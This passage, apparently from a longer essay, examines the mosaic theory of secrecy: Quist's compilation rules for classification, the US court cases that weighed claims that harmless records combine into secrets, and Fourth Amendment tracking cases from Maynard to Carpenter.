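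The number of possible pairs rises as quickly with records as it does with AI models, so volume is a good reason to look for dangerous combinations. But it doesn't show that any particular pair is harmful. In its 2025 instructions, the Department of Defense similarly says that authorities should avoid classifying data merely because there is a lot of it in one place, unless they can explain the damage that disclosure would cause.

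Classifying too much also creates work. In November 2026, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* reported that officials wanted to make the Defense Department's growing volume of classified material easier to manage.

### The Coolidge Committee and the "added factor"

The dispute over classifying compilations goes back at least to 1956, when a committee appointed by the Secretary of Defense reported on the department's handling of secrets. C. A. Coolidge, a former Assistant Secretary of Defense, chaired it, and the other four members were retired senior officers. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Arvin Quist's 1991 analysis for the Department of Energy, reports that the committee cited the classification of compilations of unclassified data as an example of the department's "attempt to do the impossible" by keeping secret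 what it could no longer withhold.

The department continued the practice, but its 1982 regulation described it as an exception. Officials normally should not classify a compilation of unclassified items, except in unusual circumstances where the combination provided "an added factor" that warranted it. The regulation came 26 years after the committee's report and wasn't a direct reply, but it contains a possible answer. An official who classifies a compilation is trying to protect what the items reveal together, and doesn't have to pretend that the items themselves are secret.

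This answer works only if outsiders can't easily get all the items. If both battery records are on public websites, anyone can put them together, and the committee's criticism still applies. But unclassified information isn't necessarily public. The Department of Defense requires a separate review before publishing even declassified information. If the travel records and the contract notice are in separate internal files, classifying a combined file makes sense, because without it a spy would have to find both and notice the connection.

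Officials might also keep individual items from the public without classifying them. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* describes a proposal to let the defence secretary withhold controlled unclassified information. Withholding it would make it harder for outsiders to assemble a harmful combination, but could also hide many records the public has good reason to see.

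### Quist's rule and the keystone principle

Quist proposed that officials should not classify a compilation if all its components are unclassified, including the information that comes from their context, and the compiler has added no information of substance. Secrecy is expensive, so protecting something an adversary can put together without spying is wasteful. Making staff guard information that obviously can't be protected also damages the credibility of the whole classification system.

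The rule follows from what Quist calls the keystone principle, which the Department of Energy had stated in several of its classification guides. Officials must not divide a secret into parts that are all unclassified. Quist compares this to cutting a secret photograph into puzzle pieces. Officials must protect at least one key piece, so that nobody can complete the picture from the others. If they have correctly judged every piece to be unclassified, the assembled picture can't reveal a secret.

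In the battery example, keeping either the travel records or the contract notice secret is enough, and the principle doesn't determine which one officials should protect. The better choice would probably be the one the public needs less and the government can protect more easily. But the laboratory and the contracting office each control only one of the two, so they would have to agree on who should withhold theirs.

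Protecting one key item isn't always enough. In 1959 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the US nuclear programme, discussed production and shipping records that each covered a minor quantity or a short period, but could reveal an important total if someone collected enough of them. The commission's solution was to protect enough records that the rest would be too few to reveal the total. For example, if any 10 of 12 monthly records reveal the year's output, officials have to protect at least three, which leaves only nine for an adversary to collect.

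### The expert reader

Quist says that officials looking for the key piece must assume that anyone who receives an item is highly qualified in the field and knows all the related unclassified information the government has already released. If the travel records have already been released, an official deciding on the contract notice must assume the reader knows about the expert's visits. That reader would guess the secret from the notice, so the official should protect the notice.

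This puts the burden on whichever item comes second, just as judging AI models by marginal risk puts it on the second developer. It is also hard for the official to apply, since they may not be an expert on batteries or know what other agencies have published. Because it covers only what the government has already issued, it doesn't help if the laboratory and the contracting office publish their records on the same day.

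When a compilation of unclassified items seems to reveal a secret, Quist thinks the original guidance was probably mistaken, because whoever wrote it didn't consider everything an expert could infer. He recommends revising the guidance to classify one or more of the items. This is good advice for items still inside the government, but it comes too late for those already released.

Quist also suggests why the Department of Defense relied on compilations more than the Department of Energy did. The Department of Defense marked the classification of each paragraph separately. The Department of Energy didn't do this for secret nuclear information, partly because the right classification of one paragraph can depend on the others. Officials who judge paragraphs one at a time may miss a connection and then have to classify the whole document to correct the error. Quist admits that this explanation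 is oversimplified, but it is plausible. Obama's order still requires agencies to show which portions of each classified document are secret.

### Compilation and association

Quist separates compilation from association. A compilation is an orderly arrangement of existing material from many sources. An association is a connection that makes an otherwise ordinary item sensitive. The Department of Defense gives the example of common electronic circuits that control frequencies. Anyone can buy these circuits, so they aren't secret, but the fact that a particular weapon uses them might be.

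An association between items is itself information, so officials can classify it directly, without a special rule for compilations. For example, they can keep a weapon's parts list secret while leaving the manufacturer's catalogue public.

Section 1.7(e) combines the two ideas by allowing officials to classify a compilation when it reveals an association. Earlier rules were less clear. A 1982 order let officials consider the damage that information might cause "in the context of other information". Some people took this as permission to classify compilations, but Quist thought it referred to associations.

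The present rule, section 1.7(e) of the order, is close to Quist's view of what makes a combination sensitive, since both require more than a set of harmless facts. But Quist would protect the item that reveals the connection, whereas section 1.7(e) lets officials protect the collection and leave every item unclassified. Quist's method is safer when an adversary can easily gather the items. Section 1.7(e) keeps more information available, and may be good enough when the items are scattered through files that outsiders rarely see.

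### When a compiler adds expertise

Quist's rule applies only to bare collections. His examples include a map of land ownership drawn from public records, a table of road distances between cities, and an alphabetical directory of a city's residents. A clerk with no special knowledge could produce any of these, and they contain nothing that wasn't in the sources.

Other collections depend on a specialist's judgment. Compilers of a chemistry and physics handbook choose the measurements they consider reliable, and scientists writing review articles assess the strengths and weaknesses of earlier work. Readers learn which results to trust, and that is new information. Officials should judge this added information by the usual standards and classify the collection if the addition is secret in itself or becomes secret when associated with the existing facts.

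The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance had a similar exception for an "additional factor". Even if every item in a list was unclassified, the fact that the list was complete for its intended purpose or represented an official evaluation might be secret.

Quist supports the distinction by comparing it with commercial law. A company can't claim a combination of common workshop practices as a trade secret unless the combination is unique in some way. Copyright can likewise protect an original selection or arrangement of facts, but not the facts themselves. These comparisons show that other areas of law treat bare collections and creative ones differently, but not that bare collections are harmless, because neither trade secret law nor copyright is meant to keep information from an enemy.

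It can also be hard to tell whether a compiler has added anything. A clerk who knows nothing about batteries could sort the expert's travel records by date, and the sorted list might show that the expert always visits just before a submarine test. Quist himself counted dates as added information when discussing a court case about a list of government memoranda. If sorting a list can add information, officials would do better to ask what a reader could learn from it than to rely on the compiler's expertise.

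Quist considered one more exception, for collections that take much work to assemble. Officials sometimes keep scientific data secret even though an adversary could eventually reproduce them, because reproducing them takes the adversary time and money. During the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, one guideline for such decisions was 15 person-years of effort. Quist decided that this reasoning should not extend to collections that need only clerical work.

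That may be too strict, since a delay can be valuable whether scientists or clerks have to do the work. But officials who relied on delay would need to review their decision regularly, because a collection that once took clerks 15 years might now take a computer an afternoon.

### How many missile silos?

A classification rule can have a clear purpose and still be too vague to apply. Quist repeats a puzzle E. Smith published in 1982. Suppose the location of one missile silo is unclassified, but the locations of all 500 together are secret. How should a list of 23 silos be classified, or a list of 498 or 499?

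If only the complete list is secret, officials could publish 499 of the 500 silo locations and protect just one. A lower limit would protect more, but it would have to apply to everything the government has released, not just to each list. If a limit of 100 applied to each list separately, officials could release all 500 locations in six lists of 99 or fewer.

| Possible rule | List of 23 | List of 499 | Main problem |
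|---|---|---|---|
| Only the full list is secret | Unclassified | Unclassified | Almost every location can become public |
| Any list of 100 or more is secret | Unclassified | Secret | Several short lists can replace a long one |
| A "substantially complete" list is secret | Probably unclassified | Probably secret | Nobody knows where the limit is |
| The guide names the silos that are open | Depends on which silos | Secret if it includes any protected silo | Someone must decide how many to protect |

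The last rule follows from the keystone principle. If a guide makes the location of "a silo" unclassified, that applies to each of the 500 silos, so different people could ask for one location each until together they had them all. To prevent this, the guide has to name the silos whose locations are unclassified and classify the location of each of the others.

The keystone principle doesn't determine how many silos to protect, because no single location turns a harmless list into a dangerous one. The danger probably increases gradually as an enemy learns more locations, so any limit will be somewhat arbitrary. The order's instruction to leave information unclassified in cases of significant doubt doesn't help much either, because an official who is unsure about 23 locations should release them, but will probably be just as unsure about 24, and then about 25. A fixed limit at least stops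 this process, even if nobody can prove that the number is exactly right.

### Who decides what "substantially complete" means?

Quist found an example of this problem in guidance on equipment and materials for secure communications. Individual inventory reports were unclassified, but a "substantially complete" list of the materials at a facility was secret. Quist asks whether "substantially complete" means 75%, 85%, 95% or 99%. At a facility with 200 items, the threshold could be anywhere from 150 to 198, so two careful people could easily classify the same list differently.

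The wording also shifted the decision to people who had no authority to make it. A derivative classifier who settles on 85% is making the initial decision about what is secret, which only a classification authority may do. Strictly speaking, only classification authorities could use the guidance, although the agency surely wrote it for people without that authority.

The simplest solution is for the authority to put a number in the guide. The Department of Defense's 2025 instructions encourage this by requiring specific guidance on compilations and forbidding vague ranges such as "Unclassified to Secret". They also warn that derivative classifiers will make their own interpretations if a guide isn't detailed enough. The authority should therefore choose the number rather than leave it to derivative classifiers, but it still has to work out what the number should be.

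### Does zero damage always add up to zero?

Quist also uses arithmetic to argue that there is no reason to classify a collection of unclassified items. Suppose that releasing one Confidential item causes 1 unit of damage. Releasing an unclassified item causes no expected damage, so it scores 0, and the total for any number of unclassified items is still 0.

This argument leaves out the interaction term discussed earlier. In the battery example, the travel records and the contract notice might each score 0 but score 5 together.

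Quist's expert reader provides a possible defence of the arithmetic. Once the travel records are out, an expert who knows them could learn the secret from the notice, so the notice should have scored 5 all along. If a score of 0 means that an item causes no damage even when combined with everything already released, the total does stay at 0. But officials can give that score only after checking the item against everything else, so the arithmetic doesn't save them that work. If they judged each item alone, a total of 0 can't show that the collection is harmless.

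Weighing the risks of releasing information against the benefits creates a further difficulty, as Quist concedes in a note. If each of ten reports has a risk of 1 and a benefit of 3, each passes when judged alone. But if all ten provide the same benefit, releasing them together creates a risk of 10 for a benefit of only 3. The risks here add up without interacting, and the mistake is counting the same benefit ten times.

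Quist does accept that a collection of already classified items can deserve more protection than its parts. He gives a Confidential item a damage score of 1, a Secret item 100 and a Top Secret item 10,000. On this scale, 100 different Confidential items together should be Secret. The items must be different because 100 access codes for the same computer system, for example, are not much more damaging than one. Quist therefore allows for items that do less damage together than the sum of their scores, but his arithmetic doesn't account for items that do more damage together than that sum.

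Quist thought this rule was sound in theory but hard to apply. Someone cleared only for Confidential information might read one report with 60 Confidential items and another with 50 different ones. Under the rule, that person would then have Secret information without permission, even though both reports were properly marked and the person was allowed to read each one.

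## How have courts judged claims that harmless pieces form a dangerous whole?

United States courts have usually accepted the government's claim that harmless pieces of information could be dangerous together, but judges disagree about how closely to check it. Most of the cases arise under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request government records, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 1 covers properly classified records, including compilations. If an agency refuses a request, the requester can sue, and the agency must then justify its refusal, usually with written statements from its officials.

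In 1973 the Supreme Court gave judges little power to question a classification. Congress responded in 1974 by amending FOIA so that judges decide for themselves whether an agency classified a record properly. In practice, judges still largely defer to the agency's expert judgment instead of deciding the question afresh, and the mosaic theory is one of the reasons they give.

### From Marchetti to Sims

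An influential early version of the argument appeared in *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), decided by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Victor Marchetti had worked for the CIA for almost 14 years and had signed an agreement not to reveal classified information. After he left, he wrote about the agency and planned a book. The government asked the courts to make him submit his writing to the CIA before publication. The Fourth Circuit agreed, but allowed the CIA to block only classified information that wasn't already public.

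Chief Judge Clement Haynsworth gave a practical reason why judges shouldn't review the CIA's classifications. The importance of one item can depend on many others, so a fact that looks trivial to an outsider may matter to someone with "a broad view of the scene". Judges couldn't learn enough about foreign intelligence to have that view, so they would ask only whether the information was classified and whether it was already public.

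Haynsworth didn't identify any dangerous combination in Marchetti's writing, but he declined to review the classification because one was possible. Judge Craven agreed with the result but not with a flat rule against review. He would have presumed that a classification was reasonable and let the challenger try to prove it arbitrary.

Judges know less about intelligence than the CIA does, but CIA officials also have an incomplete view, because they can't be sure what a foreign service already knows.

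The mosaic comparison comes from the D.C. Circuit's *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War alleged that the National Security Agency (NSA) had intercepted their international messages without warrants. The NSA had put the names of about 1,200 Americans on its watchlists, but the government refused to say whether it had intercepted these plaintiffs' messages, citing the state secrets privilege, which allows it to keep military and diplomatic secrets out of a lawsuit.

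Yes-or-no answers about whose messages the NSA intercepted can together reveal a secret, even if each answer seems harmless alone. Suppose a foreign embassy sent telegrams to three of the plaintiffs, each by a different route. If the NSA admits intercepting two of the telegrams and denies intercepting the third, the embassy learns which route is safe. Judge Robb, who wrote the opinion, made this kind of argument and compared intelligence work to building a mosaic from thousands of innocuous-looking pieces. The judges also read the government's secret evidence, then gave the government "utmost deference", asking only whether there was a reasonable danger of exposing secrets. They ruled in its favour.

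This is a better argument than the one in Marchetti because it explains how the harm would happen. However, Judge Bazelon, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, thought his colleagues had taken the government's statements at face value. A Senate committee had already revealed a great deal about one of the two interception programmes, and in another case the government had admitted intercepting six of a man's messages. The trial judge had heard the secret evidence and still didn't think admitting interceptions under that programme would be dangerous. Bazelon's point was that the harm from one more admission depends on what people already know.

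Bazelon also objected that the plaintiffs, who needed the information to pursue a constitutional claim, got a weaker review than someone making a FOIA request out of curiosity.

In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court brought similar reasoning into FOIA. The requesters sought the names of the researchers, and their institutions, who worked on MKULTRA, a CIA research programme on controlling human behaviour. The CIA could not rely on Exemption 1, which covers only classified information, because it had declassified this material years earlier, as the Department of Justice noted at the time. It relied instead on Exemption 3, which covers information that another law protects, in this case a 1947 law on intelligence sources.

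The Supreme Court ruled that the researchers counted as intelligence sources. It also let the CIA withhold some institutions' names, because someone familiar with the research might use them to identify the researchers. For example, if a small college had only one pharmacologist in 1955, naming the college would be almost the same as naming the pharmacologist.

The Supreme Court gave two further reasons for deference. Congress had given the CIA's director broad authority over sources, and potential sources might refuse to help if they knew that judges with little background in intelligence could later order the release of their names. The second reason would apply even if judges always decided correctly, because sources could still fear a mistake. It's a good reason for protecting people to whom an agency has promised secrecy, but a much weaker one for withholding, say, budget figures.

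### Four cases about compilations

In these cases, the government claimed that a particular collection was dangerous. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Quist's analysis, covers four of them.

| Case | Records requested | Government's claim | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florence v. Department of Defense (1976) | Index of research report titles | Together, the titles showed research trends | Release all unclassified entries | The court dealt with the entries, not the collection |
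| Halperin v. National Security Council (1978) | Dated list of policy memoranda | The list showed what worried the government and how it reacted | Withhold the whole list | The dates and order added information |
| Taylor v. Department of the Army (1982) | Readiness ratings of 168 combat units | Together, the ratings showed the Army's combat potential | Withhold, reversing the trial judge | Deference to the Army |
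| American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense (1987) | Bulletins listing defence research reports | The entries were secret as a compilation | Send back to the trial court | The court needed more facts, including what was already public |

In Florence, the Department of Defense had published the index openly for several years before it began classifying it. The court ordered the department to release every unclassified title, which meant the whole index because all the titles were unclassified. The court never decided whether a collection of unclassified titles could be secret, so the case is only weak support for the claim that it can't.

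The list in Halperin covered memoranda issued since President Nixon took office in January 1969. Some titles were classified, and the requester eventually asked only for the unclassified ones. The National Security Council refused that too, arguing that a foreign analyst could use the full set to learn how the president studied and settled major issues. The judge agreed, but left the requester free to ask later for an edited list with the titles in "scrambled" order, if one existed. A scrambled list would show which subjects the government had studied but not when, so an analyst couldn't match a memorandum to a foreign crisis in the same week. Withholding only the information that connects the items is an alternative to withholding all of them.

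The Taylor case began when a newspaper reporter asked for four ratings for each of the Army's 168 major combat units, or 672 in total. Under an Army regulation, the ratings of a single unit were unclassified. The trial judge ordered the Army to release all the ratings and pointed out that different people could get the same information by asking for one unit each. The Army replied that it would soon have noticed such an attempt and would have refused the requests.

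The Army's reply shows that it didn't really consider each rating safe to release. If it had been willing to answer only the first few requests, a rating's status would have depended on who asked first. The Army apparently saw this problem, because right after refusing the reporter it changed its regulation to classify the ratings of single units as Confidential.

The appeals court reversed the trial judge. It relied mainly on statements by three generals that the Army had always treated the ratings as classified, and on the rule that courts defer to an agency's reading of its own regulations. It also accepted the Army's argument that putting the ratings together supplied an "added factor". Quist wasn't convinced, because a reader infers the Army's combat potential from the ratings rather than getting it from the compiler. Taylor is therefore better evidence of how much courts defer to the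 military than of when a compilation is dangerous.

The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker peace organisation, wanted bulletins from the same series as the index in Florence. This time the appeals court accepted that entries harmless on their own could be secret in context. But it asked, among other things, whether a significant number of the entries also appeared in a government catalogue that public libraries held. If most did, anyone could have assembled much of the compilation at a library, so keeping the bulletins secret would have achieved little.

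By the time the trial court reconsidered, the Department of Defense had replaced the bulletins with a publication that left out some of the information. The organisation argued that the department could therefore separate the sensitive parts of the old bulletins too, but the judge still refused to order the release of those bulletins.

### What counts as already public?

Courts often use a much stricter test than the library question. According to the Department of Justice's FOIA guide, an agency loses the protection of Exemption 1 for information that it has "officially acknowledged". The requester must show that an official, documented disclosure has made the information public, and that the disclosed information matches the requested information and is at least as specific. Press reports and rumours don't count. The test is strict partly because officials might stop briefing the public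 if each briefing forced them to release everything related to it.

The official acknowledgement test determines whether an agency has given up its right to keep something secret, while the library question is how much harm a release would add, given what people can already find. A requester can fail the official acknowledgement test even when an enemy could easily get the information elsewhere, so a court that applies only that test may overestimate the harm of release.

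In a 2017 case, the Department of Justice withheld even printouts from Westlaw, a commercial database of legal materials. It argued that they could reveal national security information that wasn't evident from the documents in isolation, and the court found this explanation reasonable. Anyone with a subscription could presumably have read the same materials, but the selection might have shown which legal questions the government's lawyers were studying.

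An agency may also refuse to say whether it has any records. Courts call this a Glomar response, after a ship that reportedly tried to recover a sunken Soviet submarine for the CIA. A Glomar response works only if the agency also uses it when it has no records. If the agency refused to answer only when it had records, people could combine its responses to different requests, like pieces of a mosaic, and learn that secret records exist.

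### Secrecy after September 11

Just Security notes that the government has used the mosaic theory more often to resist FOIA requests since the attacks of September 11, 2001. In Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice (2003), civil liberties groups asked for the names of people the government had detained after the attacks. The trial judge ordered the government to release the names, but the D.C. Circuit reversed the order by two votes to one. It applied an exemption for law enforcement records whose release could interfere with an investigation.

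The majority reasoned that terrorist groups could use a full list to learn which of their members the government had caught and which it had missed. As in Halkin, a missing name could be as informative as a listed one. Judge David Tatel, who dissented, agreed that courts should defer to well-explained predictions of harm. But he thought the government had treated all the detainees alike without explaining why it needed to hide every name, including those of people with no known link to terrorism.

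In 2002, two other appeals courts reached opposite conclusions about whether the government could close deportation hearings. After the attacks, the government had closed all those it considered of special interest to its investigation, and newspapers sued for access. The government argued that even minor details, such as how someone had entered the country, could help terrorists work out investigators' methods.

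In Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft, the Sixth Circuit ruled that the press and public had a constitutional right to attend deportation hearings. The court accepted that some details might help terrorists, but said the government had to justify closing each hearing and close no more than necessary. Judge Damon Keith warned that the government could otherwise use the mosaic argument, that harmless details can become dangerous when combined, to close any public hearing, even a criminal trial. People facing deportation and their lawyers could also tell others what happened, so closing the hearings gave only partial protection.

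In North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft, the Third Circuit found no such right, again by two votes to one. It conceded that the predicted harm was somewhat speculative but would not second-guess the government on national security. It also doubted that immigration judges could tell which seemingly trivial facts might be harmful. In 2003 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the disagreement remained.

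The two courts disagreed partly about the Constitution and partly about whether anyone could decide which hearings to close one at a time. If an immigration judge can't recognise a dangerous piece, deciding case by case won't keep it secret. But this reasoning applies to almost any public proceeding, so it sets no limit on secrecy. The Sixth Circuit accepted some risk of missing a dangerous piece to keep such a limit, while the Third Circuit accepted that the government would close some harmless hearings.

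### Why critics want closer review

*The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (Pozen, 2005) gave the first detailed account of how agencies used the theory in FOIA cases. Pozen considers the theory essentially valid but objects that agencies apply it in ways that are unfalsifiable, too broad, open to abuse, and contrary to FOIA's text and purpose.

The submarine battery example from the previous section shows why a mosaic claim can be hard to disprove. Suppose a navy laboratory refuses to release its expert's travel records because a foreign service might combine them with other information. If the laboratory doesn't say what that information might be, the requester can't show that it doesn't exist, is already public, or reveals nothing when combined with the records. If no harm follows, the laboratory can say that secrecy prevented it.

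The claim is also easy to abuse because it is so broad. The laboratory could make it even about records as trivial as parking permits. An official who wants to hide an embarrassing trip can make the same claim as one who is worried about spies, and a judge who defers to both can't tell them apart.

Pozen proposes that judges examine mosaic claims more closely, although precedent supports deference. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, he discussed a court that did its own analysis and ordered the release of information about section 213 of the Patriot Act, which allows the government to search a place and tell the owner later.

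The cases above suggest how judges could review these claims more closely. A judge could ask the agency for an explanation of how the harm would happen, like the one the government gave in Halkin. The judge could then check how much is already public, as the appeals court wanted in the American Friends case. The judge could also consider whether the agency could remove whatever connects the items, as with the scrambled list. None of this requires the judge to know more about intelligence than the agency does. An agency might not know exactly which piece an enemy lacks, but it should be able to describe the kind of piece and what someone could learn from the combination.

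Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, distinguishes the uncontroversial fact that harmless pieces can form a dangerous whole from the way people usually use it in lawsuits, as an argument for doing something, such as withholding a record. An agency that makes this argument also has to show that the particular record could contribute to a dangerous combination. If a court accepts the general fact as enough, the agency effectively wins before anyone discusses the record.

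Charles Davis, a former director of the National Freedom of Information Coalition, made a related criticism in a 2011 interview with Defense Media Network. He said the theory was so ambiguous that agencies could use it to justify far too much secrecy.

### Does better evidence change the outcome?

In *Defense and Deference*, Perlin (2020) tested whether judges really examine the government's explanations in Exemption 1 cases. Perlin graded agencies' submissions to the courts and compared the grades with the results. Courts upheld the government's claims 76.2% of the time even when the submissions were substandard, and better submissions didn't improve the government's chances by a statistically significant amount.

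This is good evidence that many judges don't insist on a proper explanation. But the government may still have been right to withhold some of those records, because an agency can explain a real danger badly. The study also covers Exemption 1 claims in general, so it doesn't show whether judges treat mosaic claims differently.

In an earlier case that Perlin describes, closer checking did make a difference. In 1981 the Washington Post requested records about the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. The dispute covered 2,000 documents and 14,000 pages, so the court took the unusual step of appointing a special master, an outside expert who examines evidence for a judge. Seven years into the case, the special master looked at a sample and found possible problems. The Department of Defense then reviewed its decisions and released numerous documents, including the text of an Associated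 Press report that its submissions to the court hadn't identified as a published news story.

Sampling is much better at finding documents like that one than at testing a mosaic claim. In a 1991 case, a judge asked to see 50 of 1,000 documents because reading them all wasn't practical. If two of the 1,000 reveal a secret together, the chance that a random sample of 50 includes both is about 1 in 400 (50/1,000 × 49/999). A judge who finds nothing dangerous in the sample has learned very little about the combination. The judge would do better to ask the agency which documents it thinks belong together and read those.

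Perlin proposes that agencies report how probable it is that a release would cause harm. They would then have to think about the risk more carefully, and judges would have something specific to question. For a mosaic claim, the agency might have to estimate both the chance that an enemy has the other pieces and the chance of harm if it does. If each is 10%, the overall chance is only 1%, and a vague statement about possible combinations can obscure how small that is. But the numbers would often be guesses that people could rarely check afterwards.

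### The government's reply

The government mainly responds that agencies know more than judges and that nobody can prove a future harm. The Department of Justice's guide cites rulings that a prediction of harm is "always" speculative "to some extent" and that judges would overstep their role by demanding proof of actual harm. Under the usual test, the agency's judgment must be reasonable, specific, plausible and made in good faith, but the judge doesn't have to fully agree with it.

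Agencies shouldn't have to prove harm with certainty, since waiting for harm before withholding a record would be too late. But the usual test already requires their reasons to be specific and plausible, so asking them to explain a mosaic claim wouldn't impose a new standard. Courts sometimes reject part of a claim. In a 2018 case about Guantánamo, a judge let the military keep most of the information secret but found that it hadn't properly classified detainees' reactions to the news that they would be moved.

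Judges often have to test an agency's explanation without hearing a full argument for releasing the records. An agency can't explain some mosaics publicly without revealing them, so it may show the evidence to the judge alone. According to the guide, courts exclude requesters' lawyers from these private reviews. One judge excluded even a lawyer with a security clearance, because the lawyer didn't have a "need to know" the information.

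Some scholars support the government's approach. Anderson, in *Is There Still a "Sound Legal Basis?"*, discusses the Bush administration's attempt to limit FOIA after 2001 and argues that courts should defer to agencies' expertise. This view is easiest to defend when a mistaken release could kill people and no one could reverse it. But mistaken secrecy also does harm that people may never discover. In Halkin, for instance, deference prevented the plaintiffs from pursuing their claim that the NSA had acted unconstitutionally.

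Requesters can still get important records through FOIA when judges defer to the government, but they may need a lot of help. In *Rays of Sunlight in a Shadow War*, Kreimer (2007) studied four cases in which people used FOIA to expose secret parts of the government's campaign against terrorism. Kreimer attributes these successes partly to honest civil servants, persistent campaigners and other openness laws.

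### Recent cases and the effect of AI

In *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (D.C. Circuit, 2019), a requester had asked for FBI records about the mosaic theory and its possible uses in handling FOIA requests. A trial judge ruled for the FBI, but the D.C. Circuit set aside part of that decision because the FBI hadn't adequately explained why it considered some files irrelevant to the request or how it knew that others no longer existed. The court didn't settle whether the mosaic theory is valid.

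A more recent concern is that AI could make it easier to combine released records. Seldon's *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks* reports on research into this danger. The primary study is *Leaving the FOIA Window Open*, a graduate thesis by Melanie Simmons, a statistician at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. She argues that Congress designed the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) for paper records, whereas agencies now release large datasets that AI can combine and analyse. Requesters don't have to say why they want records, so someone could build a sensitive law enforcement database through a series of large requests.

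The trial judge in Taylor made the same point, but software can now combine the separate answers, even across millions of records in different formats. Simmons says that sophisticated actors are already exploiting FOIA this way, but the thesis's public summary gives no example of anyone reconstructing a sensitive database. ICE has an interest in stricter rules because it has to answer such requests, though that doesn't make the concern wrong.

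The same tools could help ordinary requesters. Baron and Wilczek (2026), in *FOIA's Future*, speculate that AI agents will improve the experience of requesting records in the coming decades. Agencies currently face backlogs and growing volumes of electronic files. If Baron and Wilczek are right, agencies will probably get more large requests from journalists and researchers as well as from people with bad intentions, and the size of a request will be a poor guide to its purpose.

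Simmons recommends that agencies use AI to check for dangerous combinations before releasing records. The same method could make some mosaic claims easier to test in court. An agency could give an AI system everything already public and see whether it finds the secret, then add the disputed records and try again. If the system succeeds only the second time, the judge has evidence that those records matter. If it fails even with the disputed records, the result is harder to interpret, because a foreign service might have better tools or nonpublic information. But an agency that still wanted to withhold the records would have to explain what it thought the test had left out.

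## Why did surveillance law struggle to say how many pieces are too many?

American judges agreed fairly readily that a month of secret tracking was too much, but they never found a convincing threshold. The mosaic argument, which helped the government withhold information in the secrecy cases, limits the government in surveillance law, because observations that need no warrant one at a time may need one when police accumulate them. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court stopped basing protection on the amount of data, at least for phone location records, and protected even two hours of them.

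The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant to conduct a search, and a judge may issue one if there is a fair probability that they will find evidence of a crime. The amendment doesn't restrict police actions that aren't searches. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about a bugged phone booth, courts have decided what counts as a search mainly by asking whether the police intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

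Kerr explains in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012) that courts traditionally asked whether each step of an investigation was a search on its own. If an officer moves a stereo to see its serial number and then writes the number down, a court judges the two acts separately. If no step is a search, neither is the investigation as a whole. Quist's arithmetic for unclassified documents works the same way, since any number of zeros adds up to zero.

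### From 28 days to seven

In 2004 investigators began to suspect that Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner in Washington, was running a cocaine ring. They got a warrant to put a GPS tracker on the Jeep he drove, but installed it a day late and in Maryland, where the warrant didn't apply. The tracker recorded the Jeep's movements for 28 days and produced more than 2,000 pages of data, which helped connect Jones to a house full of drugs and cash.

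Without a valid warrant, prosecutors had to argue that the tracking wasn't a search. They had a good precedent in United States v. Knotts (1983), where the Supreme Court let police follow a car with a radio beeper because anyone can see a car on a public road.

The mosaic argument entered this area of law when the D.C. Circuit rejected the comparison in *USA v. Lawrence Maynard* (2010). Judge Douglas Ginsburg accepted that a stranger might see any one of Jones's trips, but said the chance of one seeing a whole month of them was "essentially nil". He also said the month revealed things that no single trip did. For example, an observer learns little from a woman's visit to a gynaecologist, but can guess much more if she goes to a baby supply shop a few weeks later. Ginsburg borrowed this reasoning from a FOIA case in which the Supreme Court had let the FBI withhold summaries of people's criminal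 records even though the separate convictions were already public.

Law professor Orin Kerr called this a "mosaic" theory on the day of the decision, in a Volokh Conspiracy post titled *D.C. Circuit Introduces “Mosaic Theory” Of Fourth Amendment*. Ginsburg's opinion was joined by Judge Tatel, who had dissented when the same court let the government withhold the names of detainees.

The judges left open whether officers following someone in person for a month would also be a search (attachment to the D.C. Circuit's *US v Maynard en banc denial*, 2010). Four judges wanted the full court to rehear the case. In 2011 another appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, allowed 60 hours of GPS tracking without a warrant in *United States v. Cuevas-Perez*, but the Supreme Court later set that ruling aside.

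When the Supreme Court reviewed Antoine Jones's case in United States v. Jones (2012), all nine justices agreed that the police had conducted a search. The majority reasoned that attaching a device to someone's car is a physical trespass, so it didn't have to decide how many days of tracking were too many.

Five justices, in two opinions, went further and objected to the tracking itself. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four of them, thought that for most crimes nobody expects the police to record every movement of a car for so long. He didn't say exactly when the tracking became a search, but wrote that the line "was surely crossed before the 4-week mark". Justice Sonia Sotomayor was more concerned with what the government could learn, such as people's political beliefs and sexual habits, and noted that even short-term tracking could reveal a lot.

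In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that obtaining seven days of records showing which cell towers a person's phone had connected to was a search. It left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would be. Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's records from one phone company, and a court had ordered another to provide seven days. The seven-day figure seems to have come from that court order, not from any finding about what seven days of records reveal that six don't. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who dissented, called it an "arbitrary 6-day cutoff".

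### Kerr's questions

Kerr had predicted this kind of trouble in 2012. He accepted that computers had made surveillance much cheaper and that courts might need to respond, but he thought they would struggle to apply a rule based on accumulation.

Before judges could say how many pieces were too many, they had to agree on what to measure, and they had already proposed three different tests. Ginsburg asked what a stranger was likely to see, Alito what people expect the police to do, and Sotomayor how much the government could find out. Kerr points out that most people know little about police methods and may get their ideas from television, so under Alito's test a popular drama about brilliant detectives could reduce everyone's privacy by changing what people expect the police to do.

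Judges would also need a unit of measurement. Suppose the limit is seven days. If police set a tracker to switch on for one hour a day over 28 days, that could count as 28 days or as 28 hours. If they track someone for five days, give up, and return years later for three more, the total is eight days only if the first five still count. A week of tracking can also reveal much more about someone who drives for hours every day than about someone who hardly drives.

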